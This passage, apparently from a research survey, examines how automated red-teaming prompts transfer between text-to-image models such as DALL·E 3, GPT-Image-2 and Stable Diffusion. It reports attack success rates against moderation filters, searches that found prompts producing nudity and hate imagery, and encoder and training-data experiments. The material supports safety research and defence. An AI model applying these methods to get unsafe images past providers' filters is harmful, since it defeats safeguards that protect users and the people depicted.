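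SneakyPrompt's results on DALL·E 3 show how hard it is to choose between such explanations. It succeeded with 16 of 188 prompts (8.5%) in ICER's paper and with 14 of 300 images (4.7%) in Cao and colleagues' test. In the re-test, which started from about 200 prompts, it never succeeded. The three teams used different starting prompts and procedures at different times, so the decline may be due to changes to the service or to differences between the experiments.

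### Changing only the filter

To separate the effect of filters from that of the generator, Kharlapenko and colleagues built a small version of a commercial service. They ran the open model FLUX.2-klein behind OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores content for sexual material from 0 to 1, and blocked anything that scored above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.85 blocks only content that the classifier rates as fairly likely to be sexual, while 0.05 also blocks content that it rates as only slightly likely to be.

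The team trained each prompt writer at one of two thresholds and tested it at both, using the same generator throughout. The table shows the share of images that Gemini judged unsafe for prompt writers trained with CRT and FGPI.

| Prompt writer | Trained and tested at 0.85 | Trained at 0.85, tested at 0.05 | Trained and tested at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.5% | – | – |
| FGPI, with its original kind of judge | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
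| FGPI, with Gemini as judge | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| CRT, with Gemini as judge | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

The rate for every writer trained at the loose threshold fell to zero at the strict one, although FLUX.2 could still generate the same images. Each FGPI test covered 375 images, so it could have missed a true rate of up to about 0.8%, but the fall from 8.3% is still large.

Training directly at the strict threshold didn't help, because the writers had almost no successes to learn from. During the collection of training examples for FGPI, 51 of 1,444 attempts succeeded at a threshold of 0.85, but only 3 of 1,550 did at 0.05. Many searches find early successes more easily because they run against open models with weak filters or none.

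This helps explain how a method can reach 100% on an open model and 0% on a commercial service. The generators may differ in many ways, but a strict filter alone would be enough to produce that gap. A provider can therefore block many transferred prompts without making its generator any safer. A threshold of 0.05 would presumably also block many harmless requests, but the experiment did not measure this.

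### What fresh searches find

The zeros in these tests do not mean that the systems were safe. On FLUX.2 with the same generator, filter and strict threshold, RISE, the search method developed by Kharlapenko and colleagues, succeeded with an average of 4.75% of its prompts over three runs. Gemini judged those images too, but each prompt had three attempts, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the per-image rates for FGPI and CRT.

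RISE also found prompts that worked on every commercial service the team searched. It uses the service's responses to improve general written instructions for a prompt writer, rather than individual prompts. In the first stage, it made 2,500 requests to each service. In the second, it kept the instructions fixed and made another 1,500 requests using the five most successful sets. A prompt succeeded if any of its three images was unsafe. The table gives the nudity results, first as judged by Gemini and then after people confirmed the violations.

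| Service | First stage: Gemini | First stage: people | Second stage: Gemini | Second stage: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.8% | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.3% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.Ai | 46.1% | 40.1% | – | – |

The contrast is clearest on GPT-Image-2, where none of the DREAM prompts worked but a fresh search reached 3.3%. Extra attempts can't easily explain the difference. If 3.3% of prompts gave at least one unsafe image in three attempts, then at least 1.1% of all the images were unsafe. At that rate, 2,048 single attempts would be expected to produce about 22 unsafe images. The DREAM prompts may have covered different subjects, but their failure was evidently due more to the prompts themselves than to the service's resistance to attack.

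The rates for other subjects were often higher. Adjusted for Gemini's false alarms, they ranged from 7.4% for suicide to 31.0% for hate on GPT-Image-2, and from 0.9% for self-injury to 32.9% for hate on DALL·E 3. These rates are less certain than the nudity figures because the human labellers agreed less and, for most subjects, checked only a sample of the images.

The confirmed rates also depend on how the team's own members labelled the images. An outside group might count fewer violations, particularly among borderline images. The exact rate hardly matters for the argument about transfer, though, because a few real violations are enough to show that a service can produce unsafe images even after every prompt taken from other models has failed on it.

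Another experiment suggests that gains from training on an open model may not carry over to a commercial service, even a vulnerable one. The team trained a prompt writer on results from its FLUX.2 system, and the writer's success rate there rose from 3.9% to 6.8%. On DALL·E 3, the untrained version reached 6.2% and the trained version 5.4%. With about 830 prompts in each test, that difference is well within the margin of error, so the training had no measurable effect on DALL·E 3. What the writer learned seems to have been specific to FLUX.2 or its filter.

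### Rewritten prompts, updates and retired models

Prompt rewriting makes results on DALL·E 3 especially hard to interpret. Microsoft's hosted version could revise the same prompt differently each time, so a retest would vary both the wording and the starting noise, and either could cause a low retest rate.

Rewriting a prompt could reduce or increase transfer. A language model might turn an unreadable string into an ordinary sentence and lose whatever made the string work on an open model, which would help explain Ring-A-Bell's poor results on DALL·E 3. It might also add detail that makes a vague prompt more explicit. Where a service returns the revised prompt, researchers could also run it on an open model to see how much the revision changed the outcome.

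Transfer rates can also depend on a service's moderation settings. GPT-Image-2 has two moderation levels, and Kharlapenko and colleagues describe the lower one as much more permissive. Their main results use the stricter default. If a transfer rate for GPT-Image-2 is reported without the moderation level, readers can't tell which setting it applies to.

A commercial service can change even when its name and settings stay the same. The paper describes commercial safety systems as undisclosed and frequently updated, and reports that providers often block human-written prompts that used to work. It doesn't test this by sending the same list of prompts to one service on different dates, and outside researchers rarely have the records to make that comparison. A result from a closed service is best read as describing that service on the day it was tested.

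Developers can measure transfer more easily, because they can keep old versions and run the same prompts on each. OpenAI did this with Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, but readers can't tell from the overall rates it published, 1.64% and 1.09%, how many prompts got an unsafe picture past both models. If each prompt ran once, between 0% and 66% of the prompts that succeeded on Images 2.0 could also have succeeded on Images 2.5. Publishing the overlap would give the transfer rate between these two closed models without revealing any prompts.

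Microsoft has retired its version of DALL·E 3, so researchers outside the company can no longer repeat the tests to find out why one paper reported 36% and another 0%. Future studies could make such disagreements easier to resolve by recording test dates and settings, and by sending a fixed set of ordinary prompts alongside the automatically found ones. If both sets start to fail more often, the service has probably become stricter in general. If only the found prompts do, the provider may have blocked them specifically.

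## What experiments on text encoders show

Researchers can change one component of an open model and keep the rest, which outsiders can't do with a commercial service. The text encoder is an obvious one to try because many open generators share it. Replacing it has made several models safer at once, but that doesn't prove the original encoder caused their failures.

### How the denoiser uses the encoded prompt

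The encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Its layers then adjust each vector to reflect the surrounding words. In CLIP, information flows from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for the end-of-prompt marker summarises the whole text. *SafeGuider* (2025) uses this vector to recognise unsafe prompts and reports that the pattern it relies on also appears in the encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1.

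The denoiser receives the finished vectors through its cross-attention layers. For each position i in the half-finished image, a layer calculates how much attention to give each token j:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d), where k_j = W_K · c_j

Here c_j is the encoder's vector for token j, q_i is a vector describing the image so far at position i, W_K is a table of the denoiser's learned weights, and d is the length of the vectors q_i and k_j. The layer then adds the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij · W_V · c_j to position i, where W_V is another such table.

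If two generators use the same frozen encoder, one that neither developer retrained, the same prompt gives both identical vectors c_j. But W_K, W_V and the network that produces q_i belong to the denoiser. Two denoisers trained on different images have different weights, so they can produce different pictures from identical vectors, even with the same starting noise.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, showed that an artist's style can depend on a few of the denoiser's cross-attention layers. They gave most of these layers a prompt that named an artist, and gave a few neighbouring layers the same prompt without the name. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the input to two layers was enough to remove the artist's style. In Stable Diffusion XL, it took three of the 70 layers, at a different depth.

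A shared encoder guarantees the same failure only in the extreme case where a harmless-looking prompt and an explicit one have exactly the same vectors, because any denoiser would then receive the same input for both. Usually the vectors are only similar, and the remaining difference may affect one denoiser's output but not another's.

### Small changes that derail the picture

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023) provided early evidence that CLIP's text encoder is fragile in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*. They added five characters to harmless prompts, choosing the characters that changed each prompt's encoding as much as possible. The search used only CLIP and generated no images. They then gave the altered prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

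One experiment used the CLIP score, which measures similarity between text and images, to check how well images matched the original wording of 20 prompts, with ten images per prompt. The average score was 0.277 for unaltered prompts, 0.271 after adding five random characters, and 0.203 after adding the characters found by the most effective search. An earlier method had needed 10,000 queries to the image generator for each altered prompt.

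The added characters didn't seem to work through their ordinary meaning. In one case they turned a picture of a bicycle against a wall into something like a robot from a well-known film. The team wondered whether the characters had accidentally completed the robot's name, but spelling out the name hardly changed the score, which was 0.293 for the original prompt and 0.285 to 0.297 for the spelled-out versions. The characters from the search lowered it to 0.217.

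Zhuang and colleagues concluded that the weakness of text-to-image models comes from the encoder. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether the encoder was the only source. They introduced typing errors, lookalike characters and sound-alike spellings into 50 machine-written prompts and 50 photo captions. They searched for errors that changed the encoded text as much as possible, and separately for errors that changed the images while keeping the encoded text similar.

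The team then compared how far similarity fell between the original and altered texts with how far it fell between the original text and the images. For typos in the machine-written prompts, each 10-point fall in text similarity came with a fall in image similarity of about 2.1 points when the search targeted the encoder and about 4.6 points when it targeted the denoising process. Images can therefore match the original text poorly even when the prompt's encoded summary has changed fairly little.

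The size of this difference is uncertain. The slopes of 0.21 and 0.46 are 0.25 apart, but the paper elsewhere gives 0.15 as the largest gap between them, and one sentence in the paper reverses their order. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the denoiser, because the team measured text similarity with a single summary vector. The denoiser receives a vector for every token, and those vectors could have changed much more.

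Both studies examined errors of meaning, in which a harmless prompt produces the wrong picture, and neither tested for harmful images. Their results make it plausible that an unsafe prompt could exploit the encoder, but they don't show how often the prompts found by automated red teaming do so.

### Moving a hardened encoder between models

The closest thing to a component swap for unsafe images comes from AdvUnlearn, the erasure method that best resisted transferred prompts in the comparisons of protected models. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* describes how the method retrains the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 1,000 rounds. In each round, it first looks for an altered prompt that still brings back the unwanted concept, then adjusts the encoder to reduce

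loss = ℓ_ESD(c*) + γ · average of ‖ε_new(x, r) − ε_old(x, r)‖²

Here c* is the altered prompt, and ℓ_ESD is the error measured against ESD's training target. The other term keeps predictions for ordinary prompts r close to those of the original model, and γ sets the strength of this term. The denoiser's weights stay fixed, but training uses its predictions, so the finished encoder is fitted to this particular denoiser.

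The researchers retrained either the encoder or the denoiser. In the table below, attack success is the share of test prompts for which a search found a version that produced nudity, as detected by NudeNet. FID compares generated images with real ones, and a lower value means better quality.

| Method | Retrained component | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
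| ESD | Encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Retraining the encoder was much more effective, but ESD's low unsafe rate is misleading because the model also became much worse at drawing harmless subjects, with an FID of 59.10. AdvUnlearn has a milder version of the same trade-off. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 made images match ordinary prompts better, but it also increased attack success from 13.18% to 36.63%.

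They then put the hardened encoder into three other models without further training: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two community models fine-tuned from the Stable Diffusion 1 series, DreamShaper and Protogen. Each cell below gives the result with the model's original encoder, then the result with the hardened one.

| Model | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% → 21.13% | 16.70 → 19.34 | 0.311 → 0.290 |
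| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% → 16.20% | 16.86 → 19.27 | 0.311 → 0.289 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% → 61.27% | 23.01 → 27.40 | 0.312 → 0.295 |
| Protogen | 83.10% → 42.96% | 20.63 → 24.47 | 0.314 → 0.298 |

The encoder was as effective at protecting Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the model it came from. It helped the community models much less, reducing attack success by about half on Protogen and a third on DreamShaper. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 142 prompts. At that size, each figure has a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points, so chance can't explain the large differences between models. Image quality fell in all four models, and DreamShaper had the smallest safety gain and the largest rise in FID.

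DreamShaper and Protogen may respond differently because their makers changed the denoiser, whereas AdvUnlearn trained its encoder with the denoiser from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The makers may also have changed the original encoders, in which case the swap removed those changes as well as adding the protection. All four models are closely related, so the test can't show whether the encoder would protect a model from another family.

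The search method, UnlearnDiffAtk, generates new prompts for each model, so these figures are not transfer rates. This makes the test demanding for the defence, because the search could adapt to the new encoder. But the test doesn't show how well a fixed list of prompts that had worked with the original encoder would have worked with the new one.

The hardened encoder was less effective against a search that could use vectors not corresponding to any real word. That search succeeded 39.44% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that some encoded inputs restore erased concepts across several erasure methods.

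### Retraining the encoder without the denoiser

An encoder can also make a generator safer without being trained on any denoiser's predictions. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, trained CLIP's encoder on 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts. The training kept the vectors for safe prompts close to their original values and pushed those for unsafe prompts far away:

minimise: average distance for safe prompts − λ · average distance for unsafe prompts

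The distance is between a prompt's old and new vectors, and λ balances the two aims. The new vectors for unsafe prompts must differ from the old ones, but the formula doesn't specify what they should mean.

Across four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Hu and colleagues' method removed 98.7% to 99.4% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. AdvUnlearn removed 88.8% to 97.2%, and ESD removed 79.6% to 86.7%. Hu and colleagues argue that AdvUnlearn harms ordinary images because its training objective was designed for the denoiser, but they are comparing it with their own method.

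*Safe-CLIP* (2023) also replaced the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using a version of the original CLIP encoder retrained to avoid unsafe concepts. This reduced the probability of inappropriate content by 13.5 percentage points on prompts from I2P and by 22.6 points on the paper's own unsafe prompts. The reduction may be smaller on I2P because many of its prompts are harmless.

### An encoder that tolerates misspellings

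AdvUnlearn, SafeText and Safe-CLIP all trained their encoders to suppress unsafe content. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, instead tried to make CLIP less sensitive to small changes in spelling. Their method, LEAF, repeatedly looks for a one-character change that disrupts the encoding of a caption, then trains the new encoder f to reduce

‖f_CLIP(S) − f(S′)‖²

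where S is the original caption and S′ is the altered one. The new encoder should therefore represent a misspelled caption in roughly the way the original CLIP represents the correct one. Since the vectors stay close to CLIP's, a generator can use the new encoder without retraining.

The team put LEAF encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL and gave both models harmless photo captions with up to four altered characters. For each encoder, the team searched for the alterations that changed the encoded caption most. They didn't allow changes that created new English words, because if "bear" became "beer", a picture of beer would be correct.

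The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. "Match" is the CLIP score between the image and the original caption, here on a scale of 0 to 100. "Flagged" is the share of images that triggered the model's filter for unsafe content.

| Characters changed | Match: CLIP | Match: LEAF | Flagged: CLIP | Flagged: Safe-CLIP | Flagged: LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 0.64% | 0.44% | 0.46% |
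| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 0.96% | 0.48% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 2.16% | 1.08% | 0.62% |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 2.52% | 1.10% | 1.26% |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 2.70% | 1.56% | 1.44% |

With the original encoder, changing two characters raised the share of flagged images from 0.64% to 2.16%. These percentages fit a test of 5,000 captions, so the number of flagged images rose from 32 to 108. With LEAF, it rose only from 23 to 31. LEAF did about as well as Safe-CLIP overall, even though its training had nothing to do with unsafe content.

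This is the most direct evidence that encoder errors can lead to unsafe images. The captions were harmless, the denoiser was the same in every test, and using an encoder that handled misspellings better led to fewer flagged images. But the numbers are small, and they depend on an automatic filter that may wrongly flag garbled images. The search was also designed to change the meaning of the captions, not to produce harmful images, so it may have exploited different weaknesses than red-teaming searches do.

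Replacing both of Stable Diffusion XL's text encoders raised the match with the original caption from 24.65 to 27.14 when two characters were altered. Correcting the same kind of fragility therefore helped two generators with different denoisers, but the paper gives no flagged rates for Stable Diffusion XL.

### A point of control is not necessarily a cause

The encoder swaps show that developers can block unsafe content in several models by changing the text encoder they share, because the denoiser receives the prompt through it. This doesn't establish that the original encoder caused those models to fail.

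The original text encoder represents an ordinary explicit prompt correctly, and the denoiser draws what the prompt describes. A retrained encoder can prevent this by giving the prompt different vectors. SafeText retrains the encoder to move unsafe prompts away from their original encodings, whether or not those encodings were accurate. Its results would therefore look much the same even if all unsafe prompts worked through their ordinary meanings.

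Producing an unsafe picture probably depends on both the encoder and the denoiser, so changing either one can prevent it. ESD lowers the unsafe rate by retraining the denoiser and leaving the encoder alone. If a successful repair showed where a failure came from, ESD's success would mean the cause was in the denoiser and AdvUnlearn's would mean it was in the encoder, even though both methods start from the same model.

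A better argument for attributing transfer to the text encoder comes from *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). The paper disrupted a prompt, then restored the original signal in one part of the model at a time to find which part could recover the picture. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, only the first layer could do so, while in the denoiser the relevant parts were spread widely. This suggests that the encoder's influence on objects and styles is unusually concentrated.

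This result doesn't hold for every generator or every kind of content. Basu and colleagues repeated the test and found one decisive place in the encoder only for models that use a single CLIP encoder. They found none in Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. AdvUnlearn's results suggest that nudity is less concentrated in the encoder than other concepts. Retraining only the first layer worked well for objects and artistic styles, but protection against nudity required retraining more layers.

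LEAF provides fairly good evidence that encoder errors cause some unsafe images, but this evidence comes from misspelled captions. The share of failures that begin in the encoder is still unknown for prompts found by automated red teaming. It could be large for unreadable strings fitted to CLIP and close to zero for fluent descriptions of violent scenes.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether the encoder causes transfer, researchers would need to take one fixed set of found prompts and vary the encoder and the denoiser separately. Suppose a search finds the prompts on a model with encoder A and denoiser 1. The researchers would retest them there with fresh noise, then run them on the other three combinations of two encoders and two denoisers. The possible causes predict different results:

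| Cause of the failures | A with denoiser 2 | B with denoiser 1 | B with denoiser 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness in encoder A | High | Low | Low |
| Weakness in denoiser 1 | Low | High | Low |
| Ordinary meaning of the prompts | High | High | High |

Real prompts would probably show a mixture of these patterns, so the researchers should publish the result for each prompt as well as the averages. They would also need ordinary prompts on the same themes as a control, because a new encoder might make the model worse at following prompts in general.

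The main obstacle is that a denoiser can't use just any encoder. CLIP ViT-L represents each token with 768 numbers and OpenCLIP ViT-H uses 1,024, and even encoders with vectors of the same length may represent the same word quite differently. A fair test would require training each denoiser design with each encoder on the same images, which is expensive. *No Safe Dose* compares encoders, but as part of an experiment on training data.

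Researchers could run a simpler version with existing components by testing one list of prompts found on Stable Diffusion 1.4 on both that model and DreamShaper, with the original CLIP encoder and with LEAF's version. LEAF suits this test better than AdvUnlearn because its training didn't target unsafe content, so ordinary explicit prompts should still work. If success fell from 80% to 30% for the found prompts but only from 80% to 75% for explicit ones, most of the fall would come from correcting the encoder's fragility. If both fell by the same amount, the new encoder would have affected the found prompts no more than the explicit ones.

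Finding no difference wouldn't fully rule out the encoder as a cause, because LEAF's training covers changed characters but not changed words. A fluent prompt could still exploit some other error in how CLIP represents language. Testing for that would require an encoder that learned language independently of CLIP and a denoiser trained to use it.

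## What experiments on training data show

Besides text encoders, models may share training data, and models trained on similar web images may have learned the same unsafe associations. Testing this requires controlling the training data, which one team did by training the same generator from scratch on datasets with different shares of unsafe images.

### What developers disclose about their training images

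The best documented source is LAION-5B, which supplied the training images for the early versions of Stable Diffusion. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that the dataset's makers collected images from a public archive of web pages, together with the short text descriptions that websites attach to them. They used a small CLIP model to check how well each description matched its image, and discarded about 90% of the 50 billion pairs. A classifier marked 3% of the remaining images, about 175 million, as sexual. The makers tagged these images but left them in so that each developer could decide whether to use them.

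CLIP therefore helped select the training data as well as encode the prompts. If it wrongly linked a harmless phrase to sexual pictures, it would have favoured pairs that repeat the mistake, and Stable Diffusion could then have learned the same link from the images. This makes shared data and shared encoders even harder to separate as causes of transfer. Filtering by the tags can also miss harmful text, since *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) found hateful and aggressive captions even among the images that the classifier rated as safe.

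Developers of closed models disclose much less. The EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, but the summaries are usually too general to show whether two models share images. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers several of its image models, describes public datasets, crawled websites and user data without naming a dataset. It says filtering "may" remove pornographic or violent content. OpenAI lists data from the public internet, partners, users and its own trainers, and uses classifiers to reduce harmful material. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from Trinity College Dublin, found no summary for the pro and max versions of FLUX.2.

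Getty Images' *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* reports that the company's generator was trained on 479 million licensed images. If a transfer test found a prompt that made both Stable Diffusion and Getty's model add nudity to an innocent scene, shared web images would be an unlikely cause, unless Getty's text encoder had been trained on them.

### One model trained on different shares of unsafe images

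The team behind *No Safe Dose* trained a generator called PRX many times, changing only the training images. The main runs all used the same text encoder, T5-Gemma, which stayed frozen, and lasted 100,000 steps. The images were themselves machine-made, mostly by FLUX and Midjourney. (The paper's first author works at Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX.)

LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to detect unsafe images, flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images, or 1.2%. The team removed these to make a set with no flagged images, and added extra copies of them to make sets with 5% and 9.6% flagged images. It also made three smaller sets. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are likely to produce unsafe images. The prompts were a fixed set, many of them from image-sharing sites, and were not found by searching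 against these models.

The table shows the percentage of images that LlavaGuard judged unsafe.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 1.2 | 18.3 | 16.6 |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 0.9 | 22.8 | 20.6 |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 1.0 | 28.2 | 25.5 |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 0.5 | 29.2 | 26.4 |
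| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 0.6 | 23.8 | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 1.4 | 26.0 | 23.5 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 1.5 | 29.0 | 26.2 |

In the four largest training sets, unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 26.4% as the share of unsafe images grew. The whole increase came from adversarial prompts. Harmless prompts produced an unsafe image about 1% of the time on every model, so testing only harmless prompts would have shown no difference.

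LlavaGuard both sorted the training images and judged the results, which could have biased the experiment. Three other classifiers therefore scored the same output. Their rates for the 0% model ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, but all three ranked the 0%, 1.2% and 5% models in the same order.

The effect levels off quickly. The paper describes it with the curve

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 · pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16

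where p is the percentage of unsafe training images and q the percentage of unsafe output. On this curve, half of the possible increase has already happened at 1.2%, and output never exceeds about 27%. The curve has four adjustable numbers and the experiment covered only four different shares, so a close fit is not surprising. But the flattening is also visible in the raw results, since going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one percentage point.

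#### Share, number and exposure

The share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. Two models were trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images. Unsafe output was 20.6% when these made up 1.2% of the training set and 26.2% when they made up 9.6%. When the share stayed at 1.2%, cutting the set from about 8 million images to 1 million made no significant difference. Training on the set of 100,000 produced more unsafe output even though it had the fewest unsafe images, which the paper attributes to the set's lack of variety.

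The length of training helps to explain this. Every model saw 25.6 million images, counting repeats, so models with smaller training sets saw each image more often. The number of unsafe images a model saw therefore depended on their share of the set, whatever its size. It was about 310,000 at a share of 1.2% and about 2.5 million at 9.6%.

To separate the effect of share from that of exposure, the team trained another model on a 0.6% share for twice as long, giving it about the same exposure as the 1.2% model. Its unsafe rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% during nearly all of the extra training, so more exposure at the same share did not make it less safe. Its final rate was 18.8%, compared with 20.0% for the 1.2% model on the same sample of 4,000 prompts. That gap is within the margin of error, so the evidence that share matters at equal exposure is weaker.

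#### Repeated runs and types of content

Retraining the model with different random seeds supports the main result. Over five runs, unsafe output averaged 17.7% for the 0% set and 21.8% for the 1.2% set, but the averages for individual 0% runs ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%. Two later repeats both gave 15.6%. The published table of the five runs also seems to contain a copying error, because its first row and first column are identical. The true spread is therefore uncertain, and a gap of two or three points between single runs could be due to chance.

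Nudity and sexual content changed most consistently with the training data, while hate and self-harm showed no significant trend. The paper suggests that a model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, whereas hate depends more on context. Weapons don't fit this explanation well. They made up 37.5% of the original unsafe images and look distinctive, but their share of the output rose only from 2.9% to 3.7% between the 0% and 9.6% sets. Perhaps the images labelled safe still contained plenty of weapons.

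### Why unsafe images remain after filtering

Filtering reduced unsafe output but did not come close to eliminating it. The team calls the remaining rate a floor. They trained more models to test whether this floor depends on the filter or on the use of synthetic images.

| Training images | Number | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Random part of that set | 769,000 | 15.3% |
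| Synthetic, safe according to all four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Random part of that set | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| Real, safe according to LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

#### Unsafe images that the filter missed

The strictest filter removed another 14.7% of the synthetic images but lowered unsafe output only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Most of the images it removed were probably harmless, since at least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the original 0% set as unsafe.

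The paper argues that so few missed images can't explain the floor. They could explain part of it, though. In the main experiment, a 1.2% share raised unsafe output by about 4 percentage points, so a missed 1% could plausibly explain the 3 points that strict filtering removed. The remaining 13.6% must have other causes.

The real images came from *MONET* (2026), a public collection that already excluded every image flagged by any of three classifiers. The real set's smaller size does not explain its higher rate of 23.1%, because a synthetic set half as large gave only 15.3%. But the team filtered the real images with LlavaGuard alone, which removed about 1% of them. All four classifiers together would have removed about 6%, so 23.1% does not show how low the rate would be under the strictest filter.

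#### Combinations of harmless concepts

A model that has learned about people, knives and red liquid from separate safe pictures may be able to combine them into a violent scene. According to the paper, this ability is the most likely source of the floor. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that filtering offers limited protection, because detectors miss some images and models can combine concepts they learned separately.

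A fine-tuning experiment gives this explanation some indirect support. After further training on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all safe according to the four classifiers, the 0% model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Such pictures are unlikely to have taught it much about violence or nudity. The paper suggests that they made the model more capable and realistic, which would let it draw unsafe scenes more convincingly. The higher rate for real images could have the same cause. Researchers could test the explanation directly by removing one harmless ingredient from the training data and checking whether unsafe scenes that need it disappear.

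#### Knowledge in the text encoder

The team filtered PRX's training images, but the frozen text encoder had already been trained on other data and could still carry unsafe associations. To test the encoder's influence, the team trained PRX from scratch with the CLIP encoder used in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to avoid unsafe concepts. AdvUnlearn's encoder, by contrast, went into models that others had already trained. The table shows unsafe output for each encoder.

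| Text encoder | 0% unsafe images | 1.2% unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Unsafe training images added between 3.4 and 4.1 points with every encoder, so their effect does not depend on a particular encoder. CLIP and T5-Gemma were trained in very different ways, yet their floors differ by only 1.9 points, which could be chance. When Stable Diffusion's image filter is used to classify the images, both floors are 9.2%. Models can evidently fail on these prompts without a weakness specific to CLIP.

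Safe-CLIP lowered the floor much more, according to all four classifiers. As with the other retrained encoders, this doesn't show that the ordinary encoders were the cause.

The team also looked for unsafe knowledge inside T5-Gemma's output. It averaged the encodings of 400 unsafe prompts and of 400 safe ones, and took the difference between the averages as an "unsafe direction" v. It then removed this direction from each encoded prompt c:

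c′ = c − (c · v) v

where v has length 1. Unsafe output was 15.6% before the change and 16.8% after it, a difference within the margin of error. Removing a random direction gave 15.4%. The paper takes this as evidence that the floor comes from the generator. It does rule out a single, simple feature of the encoding as the cause, but an encoder can spread information about a concept over many directions, and this test would leave most of that intact.

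#### Mistakes by the judge

Some of the images counted as unsafe are probably badly drawn rather than unsafe. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard flagged 29% to 34% of images from models trained without any images it classified as unsafe. The rate then fell by about half with further training. A model is unlikely to be best at drawing unsafe scenes while it still draws poorly, so LlavaGuard may have misclassified malformed pictures as violent or disturbing. The team also found that when too much fine-tuning damaged the Safe-CLIP version's images, the artefacts triggered LlavaGuard.

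The low rate of about 1% for harmless prompts doesn't show how often the classifiers misjudge pictures from adversarial prompts, because more of those pictures are borderline and easier to misjudge. The paper compares its classifiers with one another but not with human labels, so the size of the error is unknown. False alarms are a smaller problem for the main result. If they are equally common for all the models, they inflate every rate but can't create a difference between models.

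### Successive releases of Stable Diffusion

The Stable Diffusion releases are a kind of natural experiment, because the developers of version 2 filtered sexual images out of the training data. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the same 1,334 prompts on three versions, generating ten images per prompt, and used Stable Diffusion's own image filter to judge the results.

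| Version | Training data | Size of denoiser | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION, without safety filtering | 860 million weights | 20.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION, with sexual images filtered out | 865 million weights | 14.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Not disclosed | 2.6 billion weights | 11.3% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to filtering, but version 2.1 also has a different text encoder from 1.5, and many things changed between 2.1 and XL. Model size is perhaps the least likely explanation, because in *No Safe Dose*, tripling the size of PRX changed unsafe output by less than one percentage point.

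A better reason to credit the filter is that the decline was mainly in sexual content. Two authors examined the images and found similar levels of violent, disturbing, hateful and political content in all three versions. A new encoder or a larger denoiser would probably have affected these subjects too. However, this comparison relies on only 30 prompts and two people's judgement.

Filtering did not remove every unwanted association. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 both added nudity to images for some art-related prompts that did not specify it, including one that specified clothes. The two versions have different encoders but were both trained on LAION, so these cases look like the shared association that the data hypothesis predicts. However, the paper presents them as selected examples and does not report how many prompts failed on both versions.

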